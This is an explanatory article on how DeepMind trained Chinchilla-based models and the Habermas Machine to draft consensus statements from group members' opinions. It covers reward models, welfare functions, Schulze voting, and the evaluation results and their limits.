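# Training language models to write consensus statements from differing human opinions, and judging the result

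## What is a consensus statement, and why have a machine write one?

A consensus statement is a short text written to be acceptable to a particular group whose members start with different opinions. Juries, treaty delegations and constitutional conventions have to produce these texts, and a person usually drafts them. Since 2022, researchers have trained language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft such statements from the members' written opinions.

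Two studies from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, established the approach. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model on the opinions and ratings of paid participants in the United Kingdom. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a successor called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and added a simulated vote to choose among drafts and a round of written criticism. Both systems run on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that is now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, though their definition of the task is less dated.

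The input is a question and a handful of opinions. In the DeepMind experiments, the questions were about British public policy, such as whether the railways should return to public ownership or whether there should be a tax on sugary drinks. Each participant had five minutes to type an opinion in private, as a paragraph of 10 to 200 words. The output is one text chosen from several drafts, called candidate statements, and the people who wrote the opinions then judge it. Bakker and colleagues use "consensus" to mean agreement among a large fraction of a group, so some members may still disagree.

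One of their examples asks whether to lower the speed limit on roads. They picked it at random from the statements that drew on three opinions about a question on which the group disagreed. One participant wanted to keep the higher limits but cut some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, and enforce them better to reduce accidents. Another wanted lower limits because slower driving would reduce pollution, tyre dust and deaths, improve fuel economy, and barely lengthen journeys. The third thought the limits were mostly fine and approved of the reductions already in force near local schools and parks.

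The model wrote, in paraphrase, that the group believes the present speed limits are appropriate but need stricter enforcement, particularly where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools. It also wrote that people need more education about the effects of driving too fast, for instance on fuel efficiency and pollution.

That text includes something from each participant. Enforcement comes from the one who worried about built-up areas, schools from the one who was content, and fuel and pollution from the one who wanted lower limits. But this last participant had given fuel and pollution as reasons for a lower limit, and the model kept the reasons while dropping the conclusion. It also dropped the tyre dust, the journey times and the road deaths. Omitting the 30 mph proposal matters more, because two of the three participants had asked for a lower limit somewhere and the statement endorses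 the current limits. The model also added public education, which nobody had asked for, and the environmental arguments now support that instead of a lower limit.

Bakker and colleagues give no ratings for this example, so we don't know whether the three participants accepted the statement. They do give ratings for another example, on whether to ban smoking in the home. Three of the four participants opposed a ban in the home, as unenforceable or as an intrusion, and one wanted smoking banned everywhere. The model proposed a ban in public places but not in the home. Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) through "neutral" (4) to "strongly agree" (7). Two strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed, and the supporter of a total ban somewhat disagreed. On a separate scale, from "terrible" to "excellent", participants rated how well a statement was written,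 whatever they thought of its position.

A version of the model without the final selection among drafts wrote instead that smoking should be banned in homes with children. Two opponents of the general ban rated this apparent compromise "neutral", although both had singled out children and one had written that smoking around children should be banned. The participant who had been most scornful of government interference in the home agreed with it. One case proves little, but it illustrates why the researchers collected ratings from the group rather than relying on a reader's sense of where the opinions overlap.

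### Summaries, votes and persuasion

A summary has to be faithful to its source, and an outsider can check it against that source. A fair summary of the speed-limit opinions might be that two people are content with most limits and one wants them lower on environmental grounds. That is accurate, but it doesn't express a view that any of them holds. Earlier research on summarising opinions, mostly reviews of products, restaurants and films, relied on third parties to judge the summaries. Bakker and colleagues point out that the researchers didn't ask the people who had written the opinions. A consensus statement is judged by whether those people endorse it, so its writer may leave out a point that a summariser would have to report, or add one that appears in no opinion. The two kinds of text can overlap, though. Tessler and colleagues observe that a consensus statement can set out a range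 of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of where the discussion ended rather than as their own position.

A majority vote picks among options that somebody has fixed in advance. The DeepMind researchers used something close to a ballot question to measure how divided each group was. Before writing, participants rated a position statement, which is the question turned into a claim, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." A participant who wanted lower limits in towns and unchanged limits elsewhere had no good way to rate that claim. A consensus statement can treat the two kinds of road separately, or attach a condition, and so create an option that was not on the ballot. But there are endlessly many possible statements, and whoever chooses among them has a good deal of power.

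On some online platforms, such as Pol.is, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Software then groups people by their votes and picks out points of agreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, accept that this lets far more people take part, but argue that it makes little use of the reasons people give, which a language model can read.

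Persuasion starts with a chosen view and looks for words that will move people towards it. In the consensus task, the model takes people's opinions as given and fits the text to them. Bakker and colleagues stress that they did not train their model to adopt a position or to persuade anyone of one, and they warn that a persuasive system could learn to argue manipulatively. A fluent text that opens with "we believe" may still shift its readers' opinions, even if the model that wrote it was not trained to persuade.

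### How a language model learns from ratings

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Given "The capital of France is", for example, the model continues with "Paris" (Bakker, 2023, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, a talk with the same title as the paper). It can write whole paragraphs by predicting one word after another.

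Prompting means writing an opening whose natural continuation is the text one wants. The 2022 prompt describes a citizens' jury whose task is to reach consensus opinions, lists the question and the participants' opinions, and ends with a line introducing the view the jury reached after a good debate. The model's continuation is a candidate statement. With a model of that period, the results could be poor. In one group, four members supported government subsidies for house prices, mostly with conditions, and one opposed them. The prompted Chinchilla produced two short sentences saying that the government should not subsidise house prices. Today's models follow instructions far better, but in 2022 this failure was a good reason to go beyond prompting.

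Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples of the desired output. This adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions (Chinchilla has 70 billion). The examples can be written by people, or they can be the model's own drafts that people rated highly.

Ratings have another use. From them, developers can train a reward model, which takes a text and returns a number that predicts how much a person will like it. The usual method works with pairs. If the reward model gives texts A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then its predicted probability that a person prefers A is

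σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, which is one half when the scores are equal. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Developers can then train the writing model towards higher scores or, as DeepMind did, have it write several drafts and keep the one with the highest score.

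A text embedding turns text into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Bakker and colleagues used lists of 512 numbers to sort their questions by topic, so they could leave whole topics out of training and test the model on those. Tessler and colleagues later used embeddings to estimate where a statement lies between "yes" and "no" on its question.

Most training of this sort pools many people's ratings as if they came from one person, whom Bakker and colleagues call the "prototypical user". Pooling is reasonable when the task is to summarise a news article, because the article determines what a correct summary contains and disagreement among raters is mostly error. It is a mistake on a policy question, as the formula above shows. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a statement that supports keeping the speed limits and 30% prefer one that supports lowering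 them. If each statement gets a single score, the best fit puts "keep" about 0.85 above "lower", since σ(0.85) is 0.7. The reward model then ranks "keep" above "lower" for every group, including a group whose five members all want lower limits. If the raters split evenly, the two statements get equal scores and the reward model cannot rank them, even though every rater clearly preferred one.

A compromise also loses to "keep". If each camp likes its own statement best, the compromise next and the other camp's statement least, then 70% of raters in the pooled comparisons prefer "keep" to the compromise. The calculation is deliberately crude and ignores how strongly people feel, but more data would not fix the problem, because the reward model has no information about who is judging.

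How often this matters depends on how often people disagree. In the main evaluation by Bakker and colleagues, at least one group member took the opposite side from the rest on the position statement in 50.6% of discussions. In a further test on unfamiliar topics, this happened in 37.1%. All the participants were UK residents from one crowdsourcing platform, and the researchers suspect that this similarity increased agreement. To handle disagreement, they used a personalised reward model, which predicts from a member's opinion how much that member will agree with a candidate statement. It produces a separate score for each person, so the designer has to decide how to combine the scores.

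### Mediators and citizens' assemblies

Human mediators use a similar technique. *Caucus* (Moore, 1987) describes a confidential meeting between the mediator and one party, away from the other. This deliberately restricts communication so that the mediator can deal privately with whatever blocks a settlement, whether bad feeling, procedure or the substance of the dispute. Tessler and colleagues call the Habermas Machine a "caucus mediator" because each participant writes to it alone and it then proposes a text for all of them. The drafting also has a precedent in Roger Fisher's single negotiating text, in which a mediator works on one draft for all sides. *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text* (Simmons) traces the method and President Jimmy Carter's use of it at Camp David in 1978, where he brokered peace between Egypt and Israel.

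Caucusing has a mixed record among people. *Antecedents and Characteristics of Caucusing in Community Mediation* used observation and interviews to study 73 cases at two mediation centres. Mediators held private meetings more often when the disputants were hostile and were failing to solve problems together. The meetings made disputants more flexible and discouraged direct hostility, but encouraged indirect hostility. *The case for private caucus* (Jerome, 2017) reports critics' complaint that the method keeps the parties unaware of each other's interests and gives the mediator full control over the flow of information. The complaint also applies to the Habermas Machine, because in its standard procedure participants read the machine's statements and never see each other's opinions. The mediator Moore describes will usually encourage the parties to resume talking face to face afterwards,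 whereas the machine's participants never meet. Tessler and colleagues concede that participants lose non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships.

The citizens' assembly is the public institution the DeepMind researchers had most in mind. Organisers draw a small group by lot so that it resembles the population, and the members hear evidence, discuss a policy question and write recommendations. France, Canada and Iceland have all used large assemblies for national decisions. Assemblies are expensive: Česnulaitytė, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a survey for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), puts the average cost at about €1.82 million. Citizens' juries, which are smaller and much more common, average 34 people, four days and about €66,600. The figure for assemblies rests on very few cases, because the survey, which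 ran to October 2019, found only six assemblies, compared with 115 juries and panels.

They are also small. The OECD tracked 716 deliberative processes of all kinds in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, involving a little over 80,000 randomly selected citizens, or about 110 per process. During discussions, some members talk more than others, some take extreme positions to gain leverage, and some say what they think the rest want to hear.

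In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues relate these limits to the political scientist James Fishkin's view that mass participation, equal influence and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. An election gives everyone an equal vote but requires no discussion. An online forum lets many people discuss, but organised interests can dominate it. An assembly offers equality and deliberation, but only to the few people invited. Time is also a constraint. A public consultation that rewrote the American rules for allocating donor kidneys won wide praise from doctors and patient groups, but it took 20 years.

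A machine that reads everyone's paragraph and drafts a text could ease some of this. Each participant gets the same text box and the same five minutes, and nobody can interrupt. The Habermas Machine produced its statements within seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But drafting is only part of an assembly's work, and probably a small part of its cost. The assembly still has to recruit members, hear expert evidence and take up days of the members' time. When Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people in 2023, they left out the fact-finding and expert testimony, and the members deliberated in groups of at most five.

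## How was the first such model trained?

Bakker and colleagues trained their 2022 model in a loop. Participants wrote opinions, Chinchilla drafted statements from those opinions, and the participants rated the drafts. The researchers used the ratings to train two models, one to write statements and one to predict how much a given person would agree with a statement. They ran this loop twice, then tested the result on new people and new questions.

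### The questions

The researchers needed thousands of questions on which reasonable people in the UK might disagree. They wrote 152 by hand, such as whether to stop MPs from having second jobs, and used Chinchilla to generate the rest. Each prompt listed ten of the hand-written questions, and the model continued the list. The researchers kept a new question if it was longer than 15 characters, contained the word "should" and did not repeat an earlier one, and they stopped at 3,500. They never put generated questions back into the prompts, which presumably helped keep the set close to the originals.

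The researchers then read all 3,500 questions and removed 578. Some made no sense, relied on jargon or assumed something false, and others were too narrow or too broad to divide people. They also removed questions that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, for example about race, religion or disability. This was a reasonable precaution with paid participants, but it probably excluded some of the disputes where common ground is hardest to find, and the results don't show how the model would perform on those.

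That left 2,922 questions, which a clustering algorithm sorted by topic. One topic held 25 questions about food taxes. Bakker and colleagues counted 110 topics in the paper and 125 in its appendix. Slides from a February 2023 talk list 111 topics for training and 14 held back for testing, so the 110 is probably a slightly different count of the training topics. The 14 held-back topics contained 302 questions. From the other topics, the researchers used 2,320 questions for training and kept 300 for a separate test on familiar topics.

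### Opinions and ratings

For training, 1,524 people joined groups of four or five through a crowdsourcing platform. Another 1,687 took part in the evaluations. The researchers recruited new people for every session to get a wide range of opinions. Each session covered four questions, lasted up to an hour and paid £15 an hour on average. The study cost about £46,000 in total.

Participants gave each candidate statement a quality rating and an endorsement rating, which measured how much they agreed with it (the 2022 paper calls this the "agreement rating"). They rated every statement twice, in different random orders, so that the researchers could check how consistent each person was. The researchers used a statistic that equals 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for the consistency expected by chance, and dropped anyone who scored below 0.6. This removed about a third of the participants in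 training and nearly as many in the evaluations. It is a good way to remove people who were clicking at random, but it may also have removed some who were unsure what they thought or who changed their minds on a second reading. A real deliberation would have to include those people.

The researchers wanted a model that could handle three, four or five opinions, so the system silently left some opinions out. For a group of five, it drafted some statements from all five opinions, some from four and some from three. Each participant rated six statements, two for each number of opinions, and some of the six were drafted without that participant's opinion. The omissions also let the researchers test whether a statement depended on the opinions used to draft it.

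### Training the writing model

The researchers began by prompting Chinchilla without training it for the task. They first used zero-shot prompts, which described the task but gave no examples. Once participants had rated those drafts, the researchers moved to few-shot prompts, each containing three worked examples with three, four and five opinions respectively. Each example combined real opinions with a draft Chinchilla had written earlier. The researchers used only drafts that had a mean quality rating above "neutral" and were among the ten that had pleased their groups most.

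Bakker and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on drafts with high quality ratings. In the main text, they give the cut-off as a mean quality rating of 6 or more ("good quality"). In the appendix, however, they report trying cut-offs between 4 and 6 and finding that 5 worked best for the training examples. A cut-off of 5 lets in weaker drafts but gives the model more to learn from. They applied the stricter cut-off of 6 to the validation set, a separate batch of examples used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The appendix is more specific and probably the better guide to what they did.

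The first round of fine-tuning used 1,525 drafts. For the second, the researchers added 2,355 drafts, many of them written by the first-round model, and fine-tuned the original Chinchilla on all 3,880. They shuffled the opinions in the prompt on every pass through the data so that the model would not learn to favour whichever came first.

The researchers chose not to hire people to write good consensus statements for the model to imitate, partly because Chinchilla's better drafts were already good enough to learn from. Earlier work on summarisation had also shown that a model trained on human examples may learn to reproduce the poor ones as well as the good ones.

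Although the aim was agreement, Bakker and colleagues selected drafts for quality alone, because they wanted the model to keep producing drafts that take different stances. A later step would choose among these drafts, and its ability to predict what people will accept hardly matters if all sixteen take the same position on the speed limit. Training on widely endorsed drafts might well have taught the model to fit a statement to its group, since the group's opinions are in the prompt, but a quality filter keeps a well-written draft even if its own group rejected it. The two ratings are unlikely to be fully separate, though, as people often think better of a text when they agree with it.

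### Training the reward model

The second model, the personalised reward model, is another copy of Chinchilla with an extra layer that turns its output into a single agreement score. Its input is only the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate statement, so for a group of five the system runs the model five times on each statement.

The researchers trained it on comparisons. Six statements can form 15 different pairs, so one participant's six endorsement ratings yield up to 15 comparisons on a question. Take someone with opinion *o* who rated statement A above statement B. Training reduces the quantity

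−log σ(r(o, A) − r(o, B)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the same function as in the pooled reward model described earlier. The quantity is small when A scores well above B and large when the scores are the wrong way round. Because *o* is now part of the input, A can score higher for one member and B for another.

Of the 15 pairs, the researchers dropped ties, which don't show which statement a person prefers, and pairs whose ratings were only one point apart. Someone who rated the six statements 7, 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2 would contribute ten pairs. Bakker and colleagues found that dropping the one-point pairs made training faster and improved the model's accuracy, even on test pairs that included one-point differences. The two rounds produced 10,434 usable pairs.

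On the test questions, the reward model was better at picking a participant's preferred statement than six simple rules, such as choosing the longest statement or the one that shares the most words with the participant's opinion. The second round of data raised its accuracy by only about 1%. The writing model's gains were also fairly small and new data was expensive, so the researchers stopped after that round.

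### Choosing among sixteen drafts

When the finished system receives a question and a set of opinions, the writing model produces 16 drafts, with the opinions in a different random order each time. The reward model scores each draft for each group member, which makes 80 scores for a group of five. The system then combines each draft's scores into one, and the highest-scoring draft becomes the consensus statement.

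The combining step uses a social welfare function, a formula that welfare economists use to turn the utilities of individuals into one figure for the group. Bakker and colleagues took theirs from a family with a single adjustable parameter, α (alpha), which measures aversion to inequality. If u₁ to uₙ are the scores of the n members, the welfare of a draft is

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α)), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1,

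W = (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), for α = 1.

At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary mean, which the researchers call utilitarian. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean, also known as Bernoulli-Nash welfare. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group. The researchers call this extreme egalitarian, or Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off.

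Suppose a group of three is choosing between two drafts. Draft A has predicted scores of (7, 7, 2), meaning two members would love it and the third would dislike it. Draft B has predicted scores of (5, 5, 5), meaning all three would mildly accept it.

| α | Combined score | Draft A | Draft B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mean | 5.33 | 5 | A |
| 1 | geometric mean | 4.61 | 5 | B |
| 2 | harmonic mean | 3.82 | 5 | B |
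| ∞ | minimum | 2 | 5 | B |

The choice changes to B at a value of α just below 0.5, so even a modest aversion to inequality is enough. Data can't settle which value is right, because that depends on how much weight a group ought to give to its least satisfied member. But users of the system can set α openly and change it without retraining either model, which was one reason for choosing among finished drafts. During data collection, the researchers drew α at random so that participants would rate statements chosen under many values.

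The arithmetic depends on a score of 5 meaning the same for every member, which Bakker and colleagues say they assume for simplicity. It also requires positive scores, since a geometric mean makes little sense with negative numbers. The table uses scores between 1 and 7 to keep the example readable, but a reward model's output is not naturally limited to that range. In the 2023 slides, Bakker and colleagues show scores from −10 to 10, which need converting before the geometric mean will work.

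### How the model compared with other models

The main version, here called the full model, was fine-tuned and chose among its drafts by the mean. Bakker and colleagues compared it with Chinchilla under zero-shot and few-shot prompting, and with an unranked version that had the same fine-tuning but produced only one draft. In each group, the statement with the higher mean endorsement rating won the comparison. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it won, excluding ties.

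In the main evaluation, the full model beat the prompted versions in more than 70% of comparisons. The full model, like Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters. A further experiment with 224 participants added a model of the same design with only 1.4 billion.

| Opponent | Win rate of the full 70-billion model |
|---|---|
| Full model, 1.4 billion | 59.4% |
| Few-shot prompting, 70 billion | 79.9% |
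| Zero-shot prompting, 70 billion | 82.0% |
| Few-shot prompting, 1.4 billion | 87.2% |
| Zero-shot prompting, 1.4 billion | 94.8% |

Worked examples in the prompt made no detectable difference at the larger size, where few-shot prompting won 51.4% of its contests with zero-shot prompting. Fine-tuning helped much more. The small model, once fine-tuned and paired with its own small reward model, won about three-quarters of its contests with the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. But it had been trained on drafts written by the large model. Bakker and colleagues suspect that a small model would have needed far more data if it had started from its own drafts, because these were poor. For example, on the house-price question described earlier, the small model with a zero-shot prompt did not mention houses and congratulated the prime minister on the public's acceptance of his policies.

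Choosing among drafts helped less than fine-tuning. The researchers describe the full model's advantage over the unranked version as similar to its 59.4% win rate over the small version. On questions where the position statement had divided a group, 65.6% of the full model's statements divided it less, compared with 58.8% for the unranked version and between 53% and 55% for the prompted versions.

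The models ranked in the same order on the 14 unfamiliar topics. The researchers estimated that, on these topics, choosing among drafts raised the odds of a higher endorsement rating by about 30%, and fine-tuning raised them by about 40% over few-shot prompting. So what the model had learned carried over to new topics. This was still a fairly easy test, because the questions took the same "should we" form, concerned the same country and went to people from the same platform.

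These win rates don't show that fine-tuning beats prompting today, because the prompted model is old. The comparison between the full model and the unranked version is probably less dated, because both used the same writing model.

A win rate also doesn't show how a statement won people over. The house-price group is a useful example because the researchers picked it at random from the questions that divided their groups. The full model's statement opens with a new sentence in favour of subsidies, and the rest is one participant's opinion copied word for word, including the line "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle". The few-shot version copied a different participant. Copying is not necessarily a failure, because one member's paragraph may already be acceptable to most of the group. But it is very different from drafting a compromise, and neither the quality filter nor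 the reward model penalises it. Copying can't be how the model usually succeeds, though, because in a separate comparison its statements beat the best of the participants' own opinions in more than 65% of cases.

### Why did the welfare function make no difference?

The researchers expected α to matter, so they had the full model choose statements by the mean, by the geometric mean and by the minimum, and asked participants to rate all of them. They then calculated each group's welfare under all three formulas from the actual ratings. If the setting worked as intended, the statements chosen for the highest minimum should have had the highest minimum rating, and likewise for the other two.

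Bakker and colleagues found no such advantage for any of the three. Only one of the nine comparisons differed from chance, and it showed the opposite of the expected advantage, with statements chosen by the mean having a higher minimum rating than those chosen by the minimum. One such result in nine could easily be luck.

They explain this by saying that choosing by the mean already helps the least satisfied members, so the three formulas tend to favour the same drafts. This is plausible. Suppose four members of a group would rate almost any sensible draft 6. Then the only way to raise the mean by much is to win over the fifth, which also raises the minimum. Also, if about half of the discussions were undivided from the start, as in the main evaluation, there was little room in many groups for the formulas to favour different drafts. Drafts A and B in the example above were designed so that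 the formulas would favour different ones.

Part of the problem may also be that the drafts are too similar. A welfare function can only choose among the drafts it is given, and 16 drafts from one model and one set of opinions may be much alike. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) takes the worst-off member into account while the statement is being written. In its best method, a search program builds the statement piece by piece. At each step, it scores every partial text by how well it suits the member it suits least, then keeps the four with the highest scores.

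To measure the fit, a language model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) calculated how improbable the statement was as an expression of each member's opinion. Lower scores are better, and a statement's overall score is the worst among the members. The search averaged 2.87, while picking the best of four finished drafts, which is closer to DeepMind's method, averaged 6.35. This large gap suggests that choosing among finished drafts can miss statements that would suit the worst-off member better.

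Human ratings might not show the same gap. Blair and Larson tested only three questions, had no participants judge the resulting statements, and ranked the methods by the same measure that had guided the search. When they compared this kind of score with real ratings from 42 people, the correlation was positive but, in their words, "somewhat low".

Prediction error is another possible explanation, and it would affect the minimum more than the mean. Averaging five predictions cancels out some of their errors, but the minimum is a single prediction, so a mistake about one member can decide which draft wins. Choosing by the mean could therefore do better for the worst-off member in practice, even though choosing by the minimum would be the right method if predictions were perfect.

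Another problem is that the reward model is trained only on comparisons between statements rated by the same person, but finding the minimum score requires comparing scores across members. If every score for one member went up by 5, the differences between that member's scores would stay the same, and the model would fit the data equally well. So there is no way to tell from the data whether a 4 for one member means more agreement than a 2 for another.

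Suppose the first member's scores for two drafts, C and D, are 2 and 6, and the second member's are 5 and 3. All three formulas rank D higher. Adding 5 to both of the first member's scores makes them 7 and 11. The mean still ranks D higher, because both drafts have gained the same amount, but the minimum and the geometric mean now rank C higher, although nobody's preferences have changed. In practice one network scores every opinion, which may keep such shifts small, but the training does not rule them out. If they were common, the scores would not be comparable between people, and α would be adjusting an invalid comparison.

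The experiment can't separate these explanations, and several may be true together. The null result does mean that setting α to protect the least satisfied member didn't guarantee a statement that this member liked better. In the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues use the reward model's scores only to rank the drafts for each member. That ranking stays the same when all of one member's scores move up or down together.

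## How does the Habermas Machine choose and revise a statement?

The Habermas Machine keeps the two trained parts of the 2022 DeepMind model, one that writes drafts and one that predicts who will agree with them. It adds simulated and real elections and lets members object to a draft before the text is final. Groups of up to five people discuss three questions in about an hour, and they know that an algorithm writes the statements.

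### One round of deliberation

Each member privately writes an opinion, usually a position with reasons, averaging 65 words. The writing model turns the opinions into 16 candidate statements. The personalised reward model scores every statement for each member, and the system sorts each member's scores into a predicted ranking. Before members see any of the statements, the system runs a simulated election. It treats the predicted rankings as ballots, counts them with a voting rule called the Schulze method, and keeps the winning statement.

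The system repeats the whole procedure to produce four statements, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplement. The members then rate each one for endorsement and quality and rank all four, and the Schulze method picks a winner from these real rankings. The four simulated elections have 16 drafts each, so the members read only four of the 64 drafts, and most of the selection is based on predictions about them.

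Next, each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The writing model receives the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement, and writes new drafts. The reward model now uses each member's critique as well as their opinion. After more simulated elections, the members rate and rank the revised statements, and the Schulze method picks a revised winner. Each member then chooses between the first winner and the revised one, and answers a short survey about whether their view has changed.

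Later papers give different numbers of drafts. Tessler and colleagues used 16 per simulated election in the experiments with participants that they published in 2024. A 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues mentions 32, but only as an example of how many such a system might generate. An example in DeepMind's public code uses four, and Blair and Larson used the same number when they ran that code.

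### What changed in training

The writing model is again the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The researchers fine-tuned it on statements that participants had rated highly for quality, using data from 2,473 people in 578 groups who discussed 1,630 questions. According to the *Habermas Machine* explainer, they fine-tuned it in three rounds, each with new participants and roughly 5,000 examples, and used statements rated above 5 on the seven-point quality scale. The same model learned to write first drafts from opinions and to revise them in response to critiques.

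The reward model has 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the writing model. Its training data now comes from participants ranking the statements directly, rather than from preferences inferred from endorsement ratings. A ranking of four statements yields six comparisons, and the model learns from them with the same kind of formula as before.

As a secondary task, Tessler and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict whether a participant would rate a statement's quality as high or low. The predicted rankings may therefore reflect good writing as well as agreement.

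### Why near-copies matter in an election

Rankings avoid a weakness of the 2022 model, which combined scores that may not have been comparable between people. Tessler and colleagues (2026) add that combining scores may reward participants who overstate how much they like or dislike an option. A ranking limits the effect of overstating, since the most a participant can do for a draft is put it first.

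But when the winner is chosen from rankings, the other drafts can affect which one wins. The 2022 model didn't have this problem because it chose by the mean, and a draft's mean score didn't depend on the other drafts. The problem matters here because one model writes all 16 drafts from the same set of opinions, so several are likely to be nearly the same.

Suppose a group of seven is choosing between statement A, which keeps the present speed limits but enforces them better, and statement B, which lowers the limits in towns. Four members prefer A and three prefer B, so A wins. Now add A2, which makes the same proposal as A in slightly different words, and suppose the members rank the three statements like this:

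| Number of members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | A2 | B |
| 2 | A2 | A | B |
| 3 | B | A | A2 |

If only first choices count, B now wins with three votes, because the copy has split the other four votes evenly between A and A2. Nobody has changed their mind about the speed limit, and four of the seven members still prefer either version of A to B.

Awarding points for each place doesn't solve the problem, because a copy can then help the original statement instead of hurting it. If we add B2, a copy of B, to the earlier example with A and B, the four supporters of A rank the statements A, B, B2, and the three supporters of B rank them B, B2, A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 8 points and B gets 10. B wins because the four supporters of A each give B a point for ranking above B2.

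### How the Schulze method works

The Schulze method, which takes its name from Markus Schulze, avoids both results. It works in four steps.

1. For every pair of statements, count how many members rank each one above the other.
2. Draw an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, and label it with the number of members on the winning side.
3. For any two statements X and Y, find every route along the arrows from X to Y. A route is as strong as its weakest arrow. The strength of X over Y is the strength of the best route, or zero if there is none.
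4. X beats Y if the strength of X over Y is greater than the strength of Y over X. The winner is the statement that no other statement beats.

In the example with A2, four members rank A above B and three rank B above A, so A wins that pair 4–3. A2 also beats B 4–3. Between the two versions, A wins 5–2 because the three supporters of B happened to prefer A's wording. Arrows lead from A to both other statements and none leads back, so A wins overall. If B's supporters had preferred A2's wording, A2 would have won. In both cases, the group gets the proposal that four of its seven members prefer.

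The routes only matter when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose seven members rank three statements, P, Q and R. Three rank them P, Q, R; two rank them Q, R, P; and two rank them R, P, Q. Then P beats Q 5–2, Q beats R 5–2, and R beats P 4–3. Every statement loses to another, so head-to-head results alone don't give a winner.

P beats R because the route from P to R through Q has strength 5, while the direct arrow from R to P has strength 4. P also beats Q, since the direct arrow has strength 5 and the route back through R has strength 4, so P wins. In effect, the method sets aside the narrowest of the three majorities. Step 4 can't itself produce a circle, so at least one statement is always unbeaten, although ties are possible.

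Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method for its "independence of clones". In voting theory, candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. Under the Schulze method, adding another clone doesn't change whether one of the clones wins. The *Habermas Machine* explainer also mentions resistance to strategic voting, though no reasonable voting rule for three or more options prevents strategic voting completely. Group members don't cast the ballots in the simulated elections, so they could influence the result only through what they wrote.

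The guarantee doesn't cover every pair of similar drafts. Two nearly identical drafts fail the definition if even one member ranks a third draft between them. The rule also can't add new proposals, so if all 16 drafts make the same one, the election can only choose its wording. And it does nothing for the three members who preferred B, which is a serious objection if the winner is supposed to be common ground.

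### Do the critiques improve the statement?

Members usually preferred the revised statement. Tessler and colleagues tested this in three cohorts, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups that completed 1,047 rounds. In the final choice between the two winners, members chose the revised one 68% of the time in the first cohort, 64% in the second and 66% in the third. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for statement length. Members of the virtual citizens' assembly also preferred the revised versions.

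These percentages may overstate how much the critiques contributed. Members saw the revised statement after putting in more work, and people tend to value things they have worked for. Someone who has just written a critique may also assume that the next version took it into account.

To test this, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as usual, then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, one that had received the critiques and one that had not. Participants ranked the statements written with the critiques higher, again after allowing for the statements' length. Effort can't explain the difference, since all the participants had done the same work before seeing the statements. The reported effect is 0.34, which means about 40% higher odds that a member prefers a statement written with the critiques, if it is on the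 same log-odds scale as the paper's comparisons with human mediators.

So the content of the critiques did help. The control doesn't show how much of the 64–68% came from the critiques and how much from the order of events, because the two occurred together in the main cohorts. The experiments also tested only one round of criticism. The procedure could continue for more rounds, but returns might fall quickly once a revision has met the main objections, and about a third of the final choices already went to the earlier statement.

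The *Habermas Machine* explainer describes a session from the supplement in which a group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The statement that won the first vote acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. The revised statements changed only minor details. By the end, four of the five members opposed fines for people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped taking part during the critique stage. Revision depends on dissenters explaining their objections, but people who lost the first vote may have the least reason to keep taking part.

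### Which parts of the machine matter most?

The session on compulsory voting was part of a test of the machine's components. Instead of offering four statements from the full machine, the researchers offered one from each of four versions:

| Writing model | With a simulated election | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | full Habermas Machine | fine-tuning only |
| Prompted, not fine-tuned | election only | neither |

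This design separates the effect of training the writer from the effect of choosing among its drafts. In that session, the full machine won the first vote and the fine-tuned version without an election won the second, but one session isn't enough to rank the versions. Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement, but they don't give the size of the difference there.

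Bakker and colleagues found the reverse in 2022, when fine-tuning the writer helped somewhat more than choosing among its drafts. The new reward model learned from more people, and from direct rankings, so its predictions may have been more accurate. The two systems also chose drafts differently. The 2022 system combined scores, whereas the new one used a vote based on predicted rankings. The four-version test doesn't separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the reward model.

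If most of the benefit comes from selection, the part worth training for anyone building such a system now is a small model that predicts people's preferences, and a general-purpose model might write the statements.

### Does a current model still need special training?

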